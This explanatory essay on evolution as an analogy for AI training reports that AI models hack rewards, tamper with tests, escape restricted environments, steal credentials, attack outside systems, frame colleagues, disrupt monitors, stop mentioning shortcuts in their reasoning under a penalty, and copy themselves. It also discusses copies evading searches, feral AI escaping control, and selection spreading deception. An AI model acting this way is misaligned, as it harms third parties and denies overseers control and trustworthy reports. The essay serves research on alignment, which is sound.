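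Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, thinks the right comparison depends on how people build the AI. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes gives three conditions for evolution to be a good model for the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. An automated outer process has to search for an inner algorithm, it has to do most of the design rather than just tune a few settings in something people wrote, and the inner algorithm has to be intelligent by itself once the outer process stops. Byrnes instead expected people to write the learning algorithm and the reward, and to leave that algorithm running while the AI works. In that case, their code corresponds to the genome and training corresponds to a lifetime of learning.

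Current language models don't fit either picture neatly. Gradient descent determines most of their internal workings, and they usually answer questions with fixed parameters, so they come closer to Byrnes's conditions for the evolutionary comparison than Byrnes expected in 2021. But gradient descent also acts directly on their parameters, as Pope points out. In the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, one reader asked whether training on very long stretches of written reasoning brings back the two levels, since a model now does a lot of work between updates. Another replied that training can respond to the content of the reasoning, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also keeps what it has learned about human values from one problem to the next, while each animal starts again.

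Byrnes's later *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) replaces evolution in the comparison with an imagined designer called Ev, who wants humans to have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them brains that learn, along with drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago and comes back today. The drives still work, but Ev did not foresee ice cream, birth control pills, drugs that suppress appetite, or people who satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Humans invented options that Ev never tested, and a capable AI could likewise invent options that its designers never tested.

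The story supports the same warning without relying on natural selection, so Pope's objection about two levels does not apply to it. However, Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch an AI and correct it. Byrnes calls this difference important but remains mostly pessimistic.

### Whether humans have abandoned genetic fitness

People also disagree about the human case. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both warn of catastrophe from advanced AI, say that humans stopped serving genetic fitness once they could reason well enough to get what they wanted in other ways. As Byrnes notes, birth rates in most countries are well below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman, and nobody spends their life savings to donate sperm. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace reply that humans have done rather well by that standard. The species has not died out, most people still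 want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets.

This reply shifts from the level of genes to the level of the species. Selection within a species favours genes that do better than their alternatives, even if they endanger the species, as the driving X chromosome does in *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Wynne-Edwards similarly inferred what animals do from what would benefit the population. Humanity could fill the galaxy even if hardly anyone cared about their genes. Survival is also useful for almost any goal, so we can infer little about what people ultimately want from the fact that they pursue it.

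Grace has a broader meaning in mind, in which natural selection favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas and tools. The historical record fits this reading, but it also fits a process that favours only copies of DNA, or copies of any molecule that works like DNA. Byrnes asks how Ev would feel if people replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, and answers that it depends on which goal we imagine Ev had. As with the doors in the maze, we cannot tell from past cases how to extend the criterion to new ones.

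Neither side thinks most people aim at genetic fitness itself. This is the part of the dispute that matters for mesa-optimization, because a developer who trains an AI to be helpful won't be reassured to learn that it is good at persisting.

### How genes keep animals on course

Genes are slow and perceive nothing, while the brains they build are fast and flexible. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller points out that most animals still eat the right food, flee their predators and mate with their own species. He suggests that AI researchers study how this came about.

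One of his examples is a simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991. Each creature has two neural networks. An action network turns what the creature senses into movement, and changes as the creature learns. An evaluation network rates situations as good or bad, and stays fixed for life. Genes set the starting weights of the action network and all the weights of the evaluation network. The environment contains food, obstacles and predators, but no reward signal. In the first generations, the evaluation networks are mostly wrong, so learning can make a creature more likely to approach predators. After many generations of selection, the evaluation networks become reliable, and learning then improves behaviour quickly.

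Miller thinks brains that tried to maximize fitness directly would do worse than brains with many separate drives. Signs of distant reproductive success are unreliable and slow, and other animals could exploit a brain that relied on them. Hunger, fear and mate preferences each respond to something an animal can detect now. He infers that a single clever reward function is unlikely to align an AI.

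The biological method was also extremely wasteful, because selection found workable drives through vast numbers of deaths and extinctions. The animals we can study are the ones whose drives worked. Developers cannot risk many failures with a powerful AI. Even the drives that worked lead an animal to reproduce successfully mainly in surroundings like those of its ancestors, which is the limitation that worries Hubinger and colleagues.

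### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues showed this limitation directly in trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels automatically so that agents have to learn general skills. In one game, the reward was a coin that always lay at the far right end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles and ran skilfully to the right, often straight past it. Placing the coin elsewhere in some training levels reduced the problem.

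An agent that blundered in the altered levels would have failed in a different way. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that a remedy for one kind of failure can worsen the other. A more accurate understanding of the world helps an agent that plans badly because it misunderstands the world, but it also helps an agent with the wrong goal reach that goal.

Varied training does not guarantee that an agent will pursue the goal it was selected for. Suppose the coin is at the right end of every level except one in 1,000. An agent that always runs to the right still earns 99.9% of the possible reward on average, so training that comes within 1% of the maximum may never correct it.

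*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a different criterion, minimizing the agent's worst-case regret, meaning its largest regret in any level. Regret is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent earned. An agent that always runs right has almost no regret on average, but in the unusual level its regret is the entire reward, so it would fail this criterion. The paper proves that an agent can come close to the best average reward and still pursue a wrong goal in new levels, and that this cannot happen if the agent comes close to the smallest possible worst-case regret. In experiments with simple grid worlds, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned wrong goals. Existing methods that look for high-regret levels did better, though they did not always find the agent with the smallest worst-case regret.

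The method can only use levels that the training process can generate. If none of those levels separates the coin from the right-hand end, the two goals have the same regret on all of them.

### When cheating earns the reward

In those games, the agents learned something other than the intended goal even though the reward was right. The reward can also be wrong. Language models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means finding ways to score well without doing the task, such as tampering with the tests that check their code.

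In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew to be hackable. The model, which they call Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat, and its behaviour outside training changed too. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward.

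Hacker-Opus seemed aligned in tests that had no obvious grader or where no misconduct would have scored well. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or collect reward beyond the current task. It behaved as though it wanted a high score on whatever task it was doing.

Most people don't pursue the criterion that shaped them, which is why Byrnes's sperm donors are missing, but Hacker-Opus comes close to pursuing its own. If its behaviour is a fair guide, its objective matched the base objective fairly well, and the fault lay in what the base objective rewarded. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, that is mainly a failure of outer alignment. Training can therefore produce a system that pursues the reward too literally as well as one that pursues something else, and evolution illustrates only the second.

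Comparing a model with its earlier version cannot by itself separate the effect of cheating from the effect of a lot of extra training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) included a control for this. It repeated an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic with four open models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS. The models were trained on programming problems, with three ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. The control models had the same training with those loopholes closed.

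In one version of the experiment, the models were first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the loopholes. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Golechha and colleagues put the cheating models through six tests of misconduct, one of which gave them a chance to frame a colleague.

| Model and run | Average misconduct across six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
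|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The increase over the control was clear for the larger Olmo model but less clear for the smaller one, because its control had also drifted towards misconduct. In two of the four models, the documents raised misconduct before any reinforcement learning. In another version that combined the documents with hints in the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but behaved better than before. So the models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but wider misconduct followed only sometimes.

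The same caution applies to real incidents. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking contributed to recent cases in which AI agents attacked outside systems without permission. Anthropic assessed its own incidents and could not identify a single root cause. It had not found misalignment that severe in its audits before release.

### Penalties and policing

One response to cheating is to penalize it, much as honeybees police egg-laying. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Because the penalty acted on the text, the model could avoid it by changing what it wrote. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

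Golechha and colleagues saw something similar with a penalty that discouraged a model from drifting too far from how it wrote before training. The penalty did not target cheating, but in one Olmo model, a stronger penalty was associated with more cases in which the model worked on an honest solution in its written reasoning and then cheated anyway.

Policing evolves only if it benefits the police or their relatives and harms them less than the cheating would. A penalty in training doesn't have to meet either condition, because engineers can impose it even if it makes the model slower or less capable.

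Policing and penalties both depend on detecting cheating, so they favour cheating that escapes notice. When worker bees eat eggs laid by other workers, for example, selection favours worker-laid eggs that smell like the queen's. The effect is worse when the penalty leaves the gain intact. A worker whose egg is eaten gains nothing from laying it, but a model that stops mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning still earns the reward for taking it. Withholding the reward from every shortcut would be closer to eating the egg, but it requires a way to recognise shortcuts that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

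Even when a penalty stops a model from cheating, the model's goal remains uncertain. It may have learned to do tasks honestly, or to avoid whatever the checks can catch. Both goals fit the training data until the checks miss an instance of cheating.

### Evidence of a represented objective

All these results concern behaviour, which may not involve a goal. The agents that ran past the coin could have been following a rule such as "go right and jump over things", which needs no search and no representation of the end of the level.

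To find out whether a network plans, researchers have to look inside it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examines a network without built-in planning that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The researchers could predict from the network's internal activity which way it would later push each box, and when they altered that activity, its moves changed accordingly. This supports the premise that training can produce search that nobody designed. It leaves open whether the network also contains a separate objective by which it judges plans, and in ordinary Sokoban puzzles the learned goal could easily coincide with the intended one.

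An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), came closer to finding a represented goal. Mini and colleagues examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. They identified eleven internal channels that tracked the cheese's location, and could partly steer the network to other places by editing them. The network also tended to head for the corner where the cheese had been in training, so it seemed to have more than one goal and to follow one or the other depending on the maze.

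| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The system scores well in training | Any objective that agrees with the reward there |
| It competently does something else in new conditions | A different behavioural objective, which could still be a simple rule |
| Its written reasoning mentions a goal | A represented goal, if training has not distorted the reasoning |
| Researchers can read a goal from its internal activity | The information is present, though the network may not use it |
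| Changing that activity redirects its behaviour to a new target | The network uses a represented goal |

Even the last kind of evidence does not establish that a network is a mesa-optimizer in the full sense, because a network can steer towards a represented target without comparing plans. Researchers would also have to find the search over plans and show that changing the goal changes which plan the network selects.

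Hacker-Opus has not met that standard. It found several different routes to a high score, which a fixed habit would be unlikely to produce, and it expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader in its written reasoning. But Google's training run shows that such reasoning can easily change while the behaviour continues. Qi and colleagues report that ordinary behavioural tests barely reveal that the model is misaligned, and they expect auditors to need methods that examine its internal workings.

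## When AI systems themselves are copied and selected

People often copy whole neural networks, although gradient descent doesn't copy the circuits inside them. A trained model is a file of numbers, so anyone who has the file can duplicate it, train it a little further or merge it with another model. Some versions end up with many more copies than others. Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success can therefore hold literally for AI systems.

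It is less clear what counts as a model's offspring. A company may run a million copies of a model and then replace them all with a new model it trained from scratch, so a very common model can leave no offspring. A replacement may also start from the old model's parameters, or share only its design or some of its training data. As with groups of animals, anyone making a claim about a model's fitness has to say whether they are counting running copies or later models.

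### Whether selection would make AI selfish

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution will give AI systems selfish traits. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, summarises his claim that competition among companies and militaries already subjects AI systems to natural selection. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, applies the conditions for selection to AI systems. The systems differ, partly because customers want different things. Later systems keep some traits of earlier ones, through learning or direct copying, and people copy the systems that seem more useful. The chapter defines selfishness as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others, which requires no feelings or intentions.

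Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, replied in a 2025 paper also called *The Selfish Machine*. They draw on Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian, and argue that it becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planning directs more of it. In their view AI resembles a domesticated animal, because people decide which systems to copy and can favour obedient ones. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

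In an article for Human Progress, Boudry uses control over reproduction as the test of domestication. Dogs meet this test because people rarely let a dog that attacks humans breed, while house cats are only partly domesticated.

Price's equation helps show where the disagreement lies. Let *z* measure how selfish a system is and *w* the number of copies it leaves. Selection increases selfishness only if Cov(*w*, *z*) is positive. If people copy obedient systems more than selfish ones, the covariance is negative, even though AI systems meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks therefore needs a reason to expect a positive covariance. One possible reason, implied by the word "seem" in the textbook chapter, is that people can select only for the usefulness they perceive.

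### Breeders and ecosystems

Szathmáry, who helped found the study of major transitions, addressed the question in *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper with the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The paper concerns AI systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution", according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criterion for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

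Engineers have bred programs since the 1960s with genetic algorithms, which alter candidate solutions at random and keep the best. In Tierra, the standard example of a digital ecosystem, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody chooses the winners. Parasitic programs evolved there, followed by programs that exploited those parasites.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think even breeding AI could be dangerous. Selecting cattle for milk and maize for size didn't make either harder to control, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that a system need not be very intelligent to do harm. The rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence, and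 a program that copied itself efficiently could eventually divert resources that people need.

The statement also warns that imperfect control selects for escape from control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of a program are running, and 100 of them carry a change that hides them from a search. Each search deletes 99% of the copies without the change. The hidden type grows from 0.01% of the copies to about 1% after one search, half after two and 99% after three. These percentages still hold if the copies multiply between searches, as long as both types multiply equally fast. If each search deletes more of the ordinary copies, the hidden type becomes the majority sooner.

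Evolution could also be faster in AI systems than in organisms because, while a bacterium has to wait for a useful mutation, an AI system could pass on what it has learned or design its successor.

The paper mainly proposes keeping the reproduction of AI systems under central human control, which the institute's statement says must be "absolute and complete". It also proposes treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing selection pressures to disfavour deception. Complete control would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and modify.

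Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, try to make the proposal measurable. They would check a deployed system for five properties: whether it can start new copies of itself, whether prompts, memories or code persist from one copy to the next, whether something changes them, whether some versions do better than others, and whether the system has access to browsers, cloud computers or other outside resources. Developers of powerful agents would keep records of each agent's descent and could not release an agent that acquires cloud computers on its own or deploys itself without supervision.

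This checklist is more useful than a label such as "feral" because it identifies what a developer could remove. An agent that rewrites its own memory but loses the changes at the end of each task has variation without heredity. Saving the memory and giving it to other agents would add heredity.

### Domesticated or nearly feral

Boudry's reply, *Domesticated, not feral*, appeared in the same journal in July 2026. A longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts the contrast between breeders and ecosystems but denies that current methods are close to an ecosystem.

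Boudry's main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry present as a step towards open-ended evolution. The system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Some changes make the agents better at writing code, which can also improve the next round of changes. But Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which consist of fixing bugs and solving programming problems, and that the scores largely determine which agents have offspring. The process therefore counts as breeding if we classify it by who controls copying.

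He is less convincing about whether more capable systems are harder to control. He notes that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, and none of those moves affects whether anyone copies it. An agent that can run commands on other computers has more options, some of which could affect whether it is copied.

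Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that the idea of domestication assumes a single breeder. Many people copy and modify open-weight models, and some select for holding users' attention, evading filters or attacking computers. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders also produced the many kinds of dog, and that harm from a model bred for attacks comes from human intentions. This answer is a good reason not to call such selection blind, but it is less reassuring about control, because a developer who selects for obedience cannot stop others from selecting for something else.

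In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics, and that precaution also causes harm, such as deaths from the air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented.

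The comparison with dogs leaves out that a language model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, whereas a dog doesn't know which behaviour will get it bred.

Boudry doubts that models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no intentions, but its genes gain copies when the display works. He argues that a deployed language model gains nothing similar, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That may be true of a single conversation, but not of the choice among candidate models before release, because a version that passes a safety test by deception gets copied and one that fails may not. Boudry also observes that companies retrain models that deceive, but they can do this only when they detect the deception.

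The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and thinks that someone will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, without a permanent winner, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But feral AI might compete with people for resources instead of living off people like a parasite, and competitors sometimes eliminate one another. Boudry mentions that humans drove many large animals to extinction, though he attributes this to an unusually large gap in intelligence.

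A reader of his essay added, in support of his argument, that feral dogs keep many traits that people bred into them, so escaped AI would also start out with the traits its developers had selected. How long it kept those traits would depend on whether they helped it copy itself, and on how quickly it made copies.

### Selection that has already occurred

Several experiments contain part of what an ecosystem scenario requires. Tierra has the whole evolutionary loop, but its programs are tiny and stay inside a closed system. The same is true of *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), in which small neural networks spread across a grid by inheritance, without training or an objective. In most of the runs that limited the networks' resources, the population neither died out nor grew explosively over 1,000 generations. In one of the runs without a limit, the grid filled up, few new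 networks could form, and the population settled into stable colonies.

Most earlier work on evolving neural networks used an outside program to copy them and add mutations. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* instead studies networks that copy themselves. This matters for control because an engineer has no separate copying program to switch off when a network copies itself.

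Language models have also copied themselves. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems did this without being explicitly told to, and another in which models broke into other computers and installed copies of themselves there. They acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Exact copies don't differ from one another, so selection can't act on them until later copies inherit changes that affect how often they are copied.

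A commenter on *What Does AI Want?* describes a more worrying incident, in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents stole credentials and set up a swarm of short-lived working environments to avoid detection, which the commenter calls functional self-preservation and replication. The incident shows that agents can operate outside their developer's control, but the account gives no evidence that some versions multiplied because of an inherited advantage.

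| Case | Status | What decides which versions multiply | Can a version spread against its developer's criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Observed | Coding tests that people chose | Only by exploiting the tests |
| Modified open-weight models | Observed | The choices of many users | Yes, if other people copy it |
| Tierra | Observed | Competition for memory and processing time | Nobody sets a criterion, but the programs cannot leave |
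| Language models copying themselves | Observed, without evolution | Nothing yet, since the copies don't differ in relevant ways | Possibly, if they reached computers the developer doesn't control |
| Feral AI | Projected | Success at copying and at avoiding removal | Yes |

Copies of one model on a company's computers have an unusually strong shared fate. They have identical parameters, and the company can retire all of them together, so none gains by competing with the rest. This aligns the copies with one another, but it doesn't align them with the company. If the model had learned the wrong goal, every copy would have it. Similarly, the cells of a Tasmanian devil's tumour can be closely related to one another and still kill the devil.

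### Selecting on test scores

Breeding can fail without any escape if the breeder measures the wrong thing. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes a simulated population of models that multiply according to their scores on an alignment test. Each model holds a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a signal, which affects the test score, and a true value, which represents its effect on the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative. Such a belief misleads the evaluator, but it need not involve a plan to deceive.

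If signals and values follow a bell curve with correlation ρ and an average of zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

¼ − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This share is 25% when the test carries no information about true value, 10% when ρ is 0.8 and zero when the test is perfect. After selection with an uninformative test, the share averaged 35%, because selection favoured positive signals whatever their true value. Average true value stayed close to zero with that test and rose to about 0.40 with a perfect one. Price's equation predicts this pattern, since selection on the score can change true value only to the extent that the two vary together.

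In another version, beliefs come from three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs have equally good signals on average, and neutral ones have weaker signals. With 10% of beliefs from the deceptive cluster at the start, Eicher reports a final deceptive share of 32%. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 32% includes every belief with a positive signal and negative value, some of which come from the other two clusters. If those clusters began at 45% each, removing every neutral belief would raise the deceptive cluster's share only to 18%. The increase is therefore probably much smaller than 22 percentage points.

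Eicher also tried several remedies and compared each with a population facing a fixed test:

| Change to the simulation | Test score | True value | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the test to target common deceptive beliefs | No clear change | −0.060 | Not reported as changed |
| Improve the evaluator's ability to detect true value | −0.101 | +0.048, uncertain | −0.044 |
| Both, with mutation in the models | No clear change | +0.122 | −0.087 |

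Updating the test on its own made matters worse, but it helped as part of the combination. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so the simulation doesn't show which of them the combination needs. It also doesn't measure how common deceptive traits are in real models, because Eicher included those traits from the start. It does show that a breeder can keep complete control over copying and still spread a harmful trait.

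### Humans and AI as one individual

*Evolvable AI* warns of a transition in which AI replaces or dominates people. Paul Rainey, who worked on the bacterial mats and on ecological scaffolding, has considered whether people and AI could instead become parts of one individual.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of their devices onto their children's. Pairs of person and AI would then differ, have offspring pairs that resembled them, and vary in success. Rainey expects selection to make the partners more dependent on each other until they no longer needed the law as a scaffold.

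An experiment with bacteria illustrates the first step. Rainey's colleagues kept 60 communities, each with a mixture of red and green cells that differed only in their fluorescent protein. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to an equal mixture, which looks yellow, and started two new ones from each. When communities were chosen at random, the faster-growing green cells took over. With selection for yellow, both types were still present after 35 rounds. An outside rule can keep unlike partners together. The experiment didn't show the partners evolving ways to stay together without the rule. Rainey bases that idea on a theoretical model.

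Like AI, hammers affect human success and pass from parents to children. Rainey argues that AI differs because it can learn from a person and respond immediately, which could make people and AI depend on each other much faster.

Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed a different version in 2025. Their opening paragraphs, which Bownds (2025) reprints in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, describe an AI system spread throughout society that advises people and learns from them but does not replicate. People would reproduce and supply energy, and the AI would be the information hub, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). As early signs, the institute mentions AI's influence on which partners and careers people choose, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

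Those signs show dependence, which is only part of what a transition requires. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* makes this clear by comparing three routes:

| Route | What reproduces | What would tie the AI's spread to people's reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting AI system that shapes society | People | Institutions that let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI |
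| AI lineages that copy themselves | People and AI, separately | A partnership that became stable over time |
| AI that parents pass to their children | Each person and AI together | A rule or custom of inheritance |

The lasting AI system changes the conditions under which people evolve, but no composite of people and AI has offspring, so Rainey says it remains largely outside full Darwinian individuality. The inherited AI is his clearest candidate for a transition from within a lineage. He thinks people could easily overlook such a transition because AI first appears as a product or tool, and they would not think of it as a possible part of themselves.

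Shared fate is the main difficulty for this route. Bacteria that pass only from a mother insect to her young depend on her reproduction, but for now AI spreads mainly between unrelated people. A company can sell the same model to everyone, whether or not they have children. If it updates every device at once, it also erases the differences between families that selection would need to act on. Developers also replace models many times within one human generation, so selection among models would have far more rounds than selection among families.

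Whoever controlled the copying could also alter the inherited software to serve their own interests. Rainey worries that a government or religious group might do this.

If a composite individual did evolve, people might not control it. When an archaeon and a bacterium formed the first complex cell, the archaeon's descendant became the nucleus, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey argues that having created AI would not protect people from ending up in the mitochondrion's position. Hochberg says such a change would not necessarily be threatening. Neither outcome implies that the composite would have a mind of its own. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats that as a separate question about how the composite is organised.

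Rainey's most practical example is about businesses, and it doesn't require parents to pass anything on. Businesses vary and compete, but they seldom produce offspring that resemble them. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system to a new place and recruit new staff. Competition could then favour the businesses that copied themselves most reliably, and they might keep only the employees who followed the AI's routines. This could happen within years because it doesn't depend on human generations. But employees could still resign, and could have children whether or not the business survived, so they would not share its fate as cells share the fate of a body.
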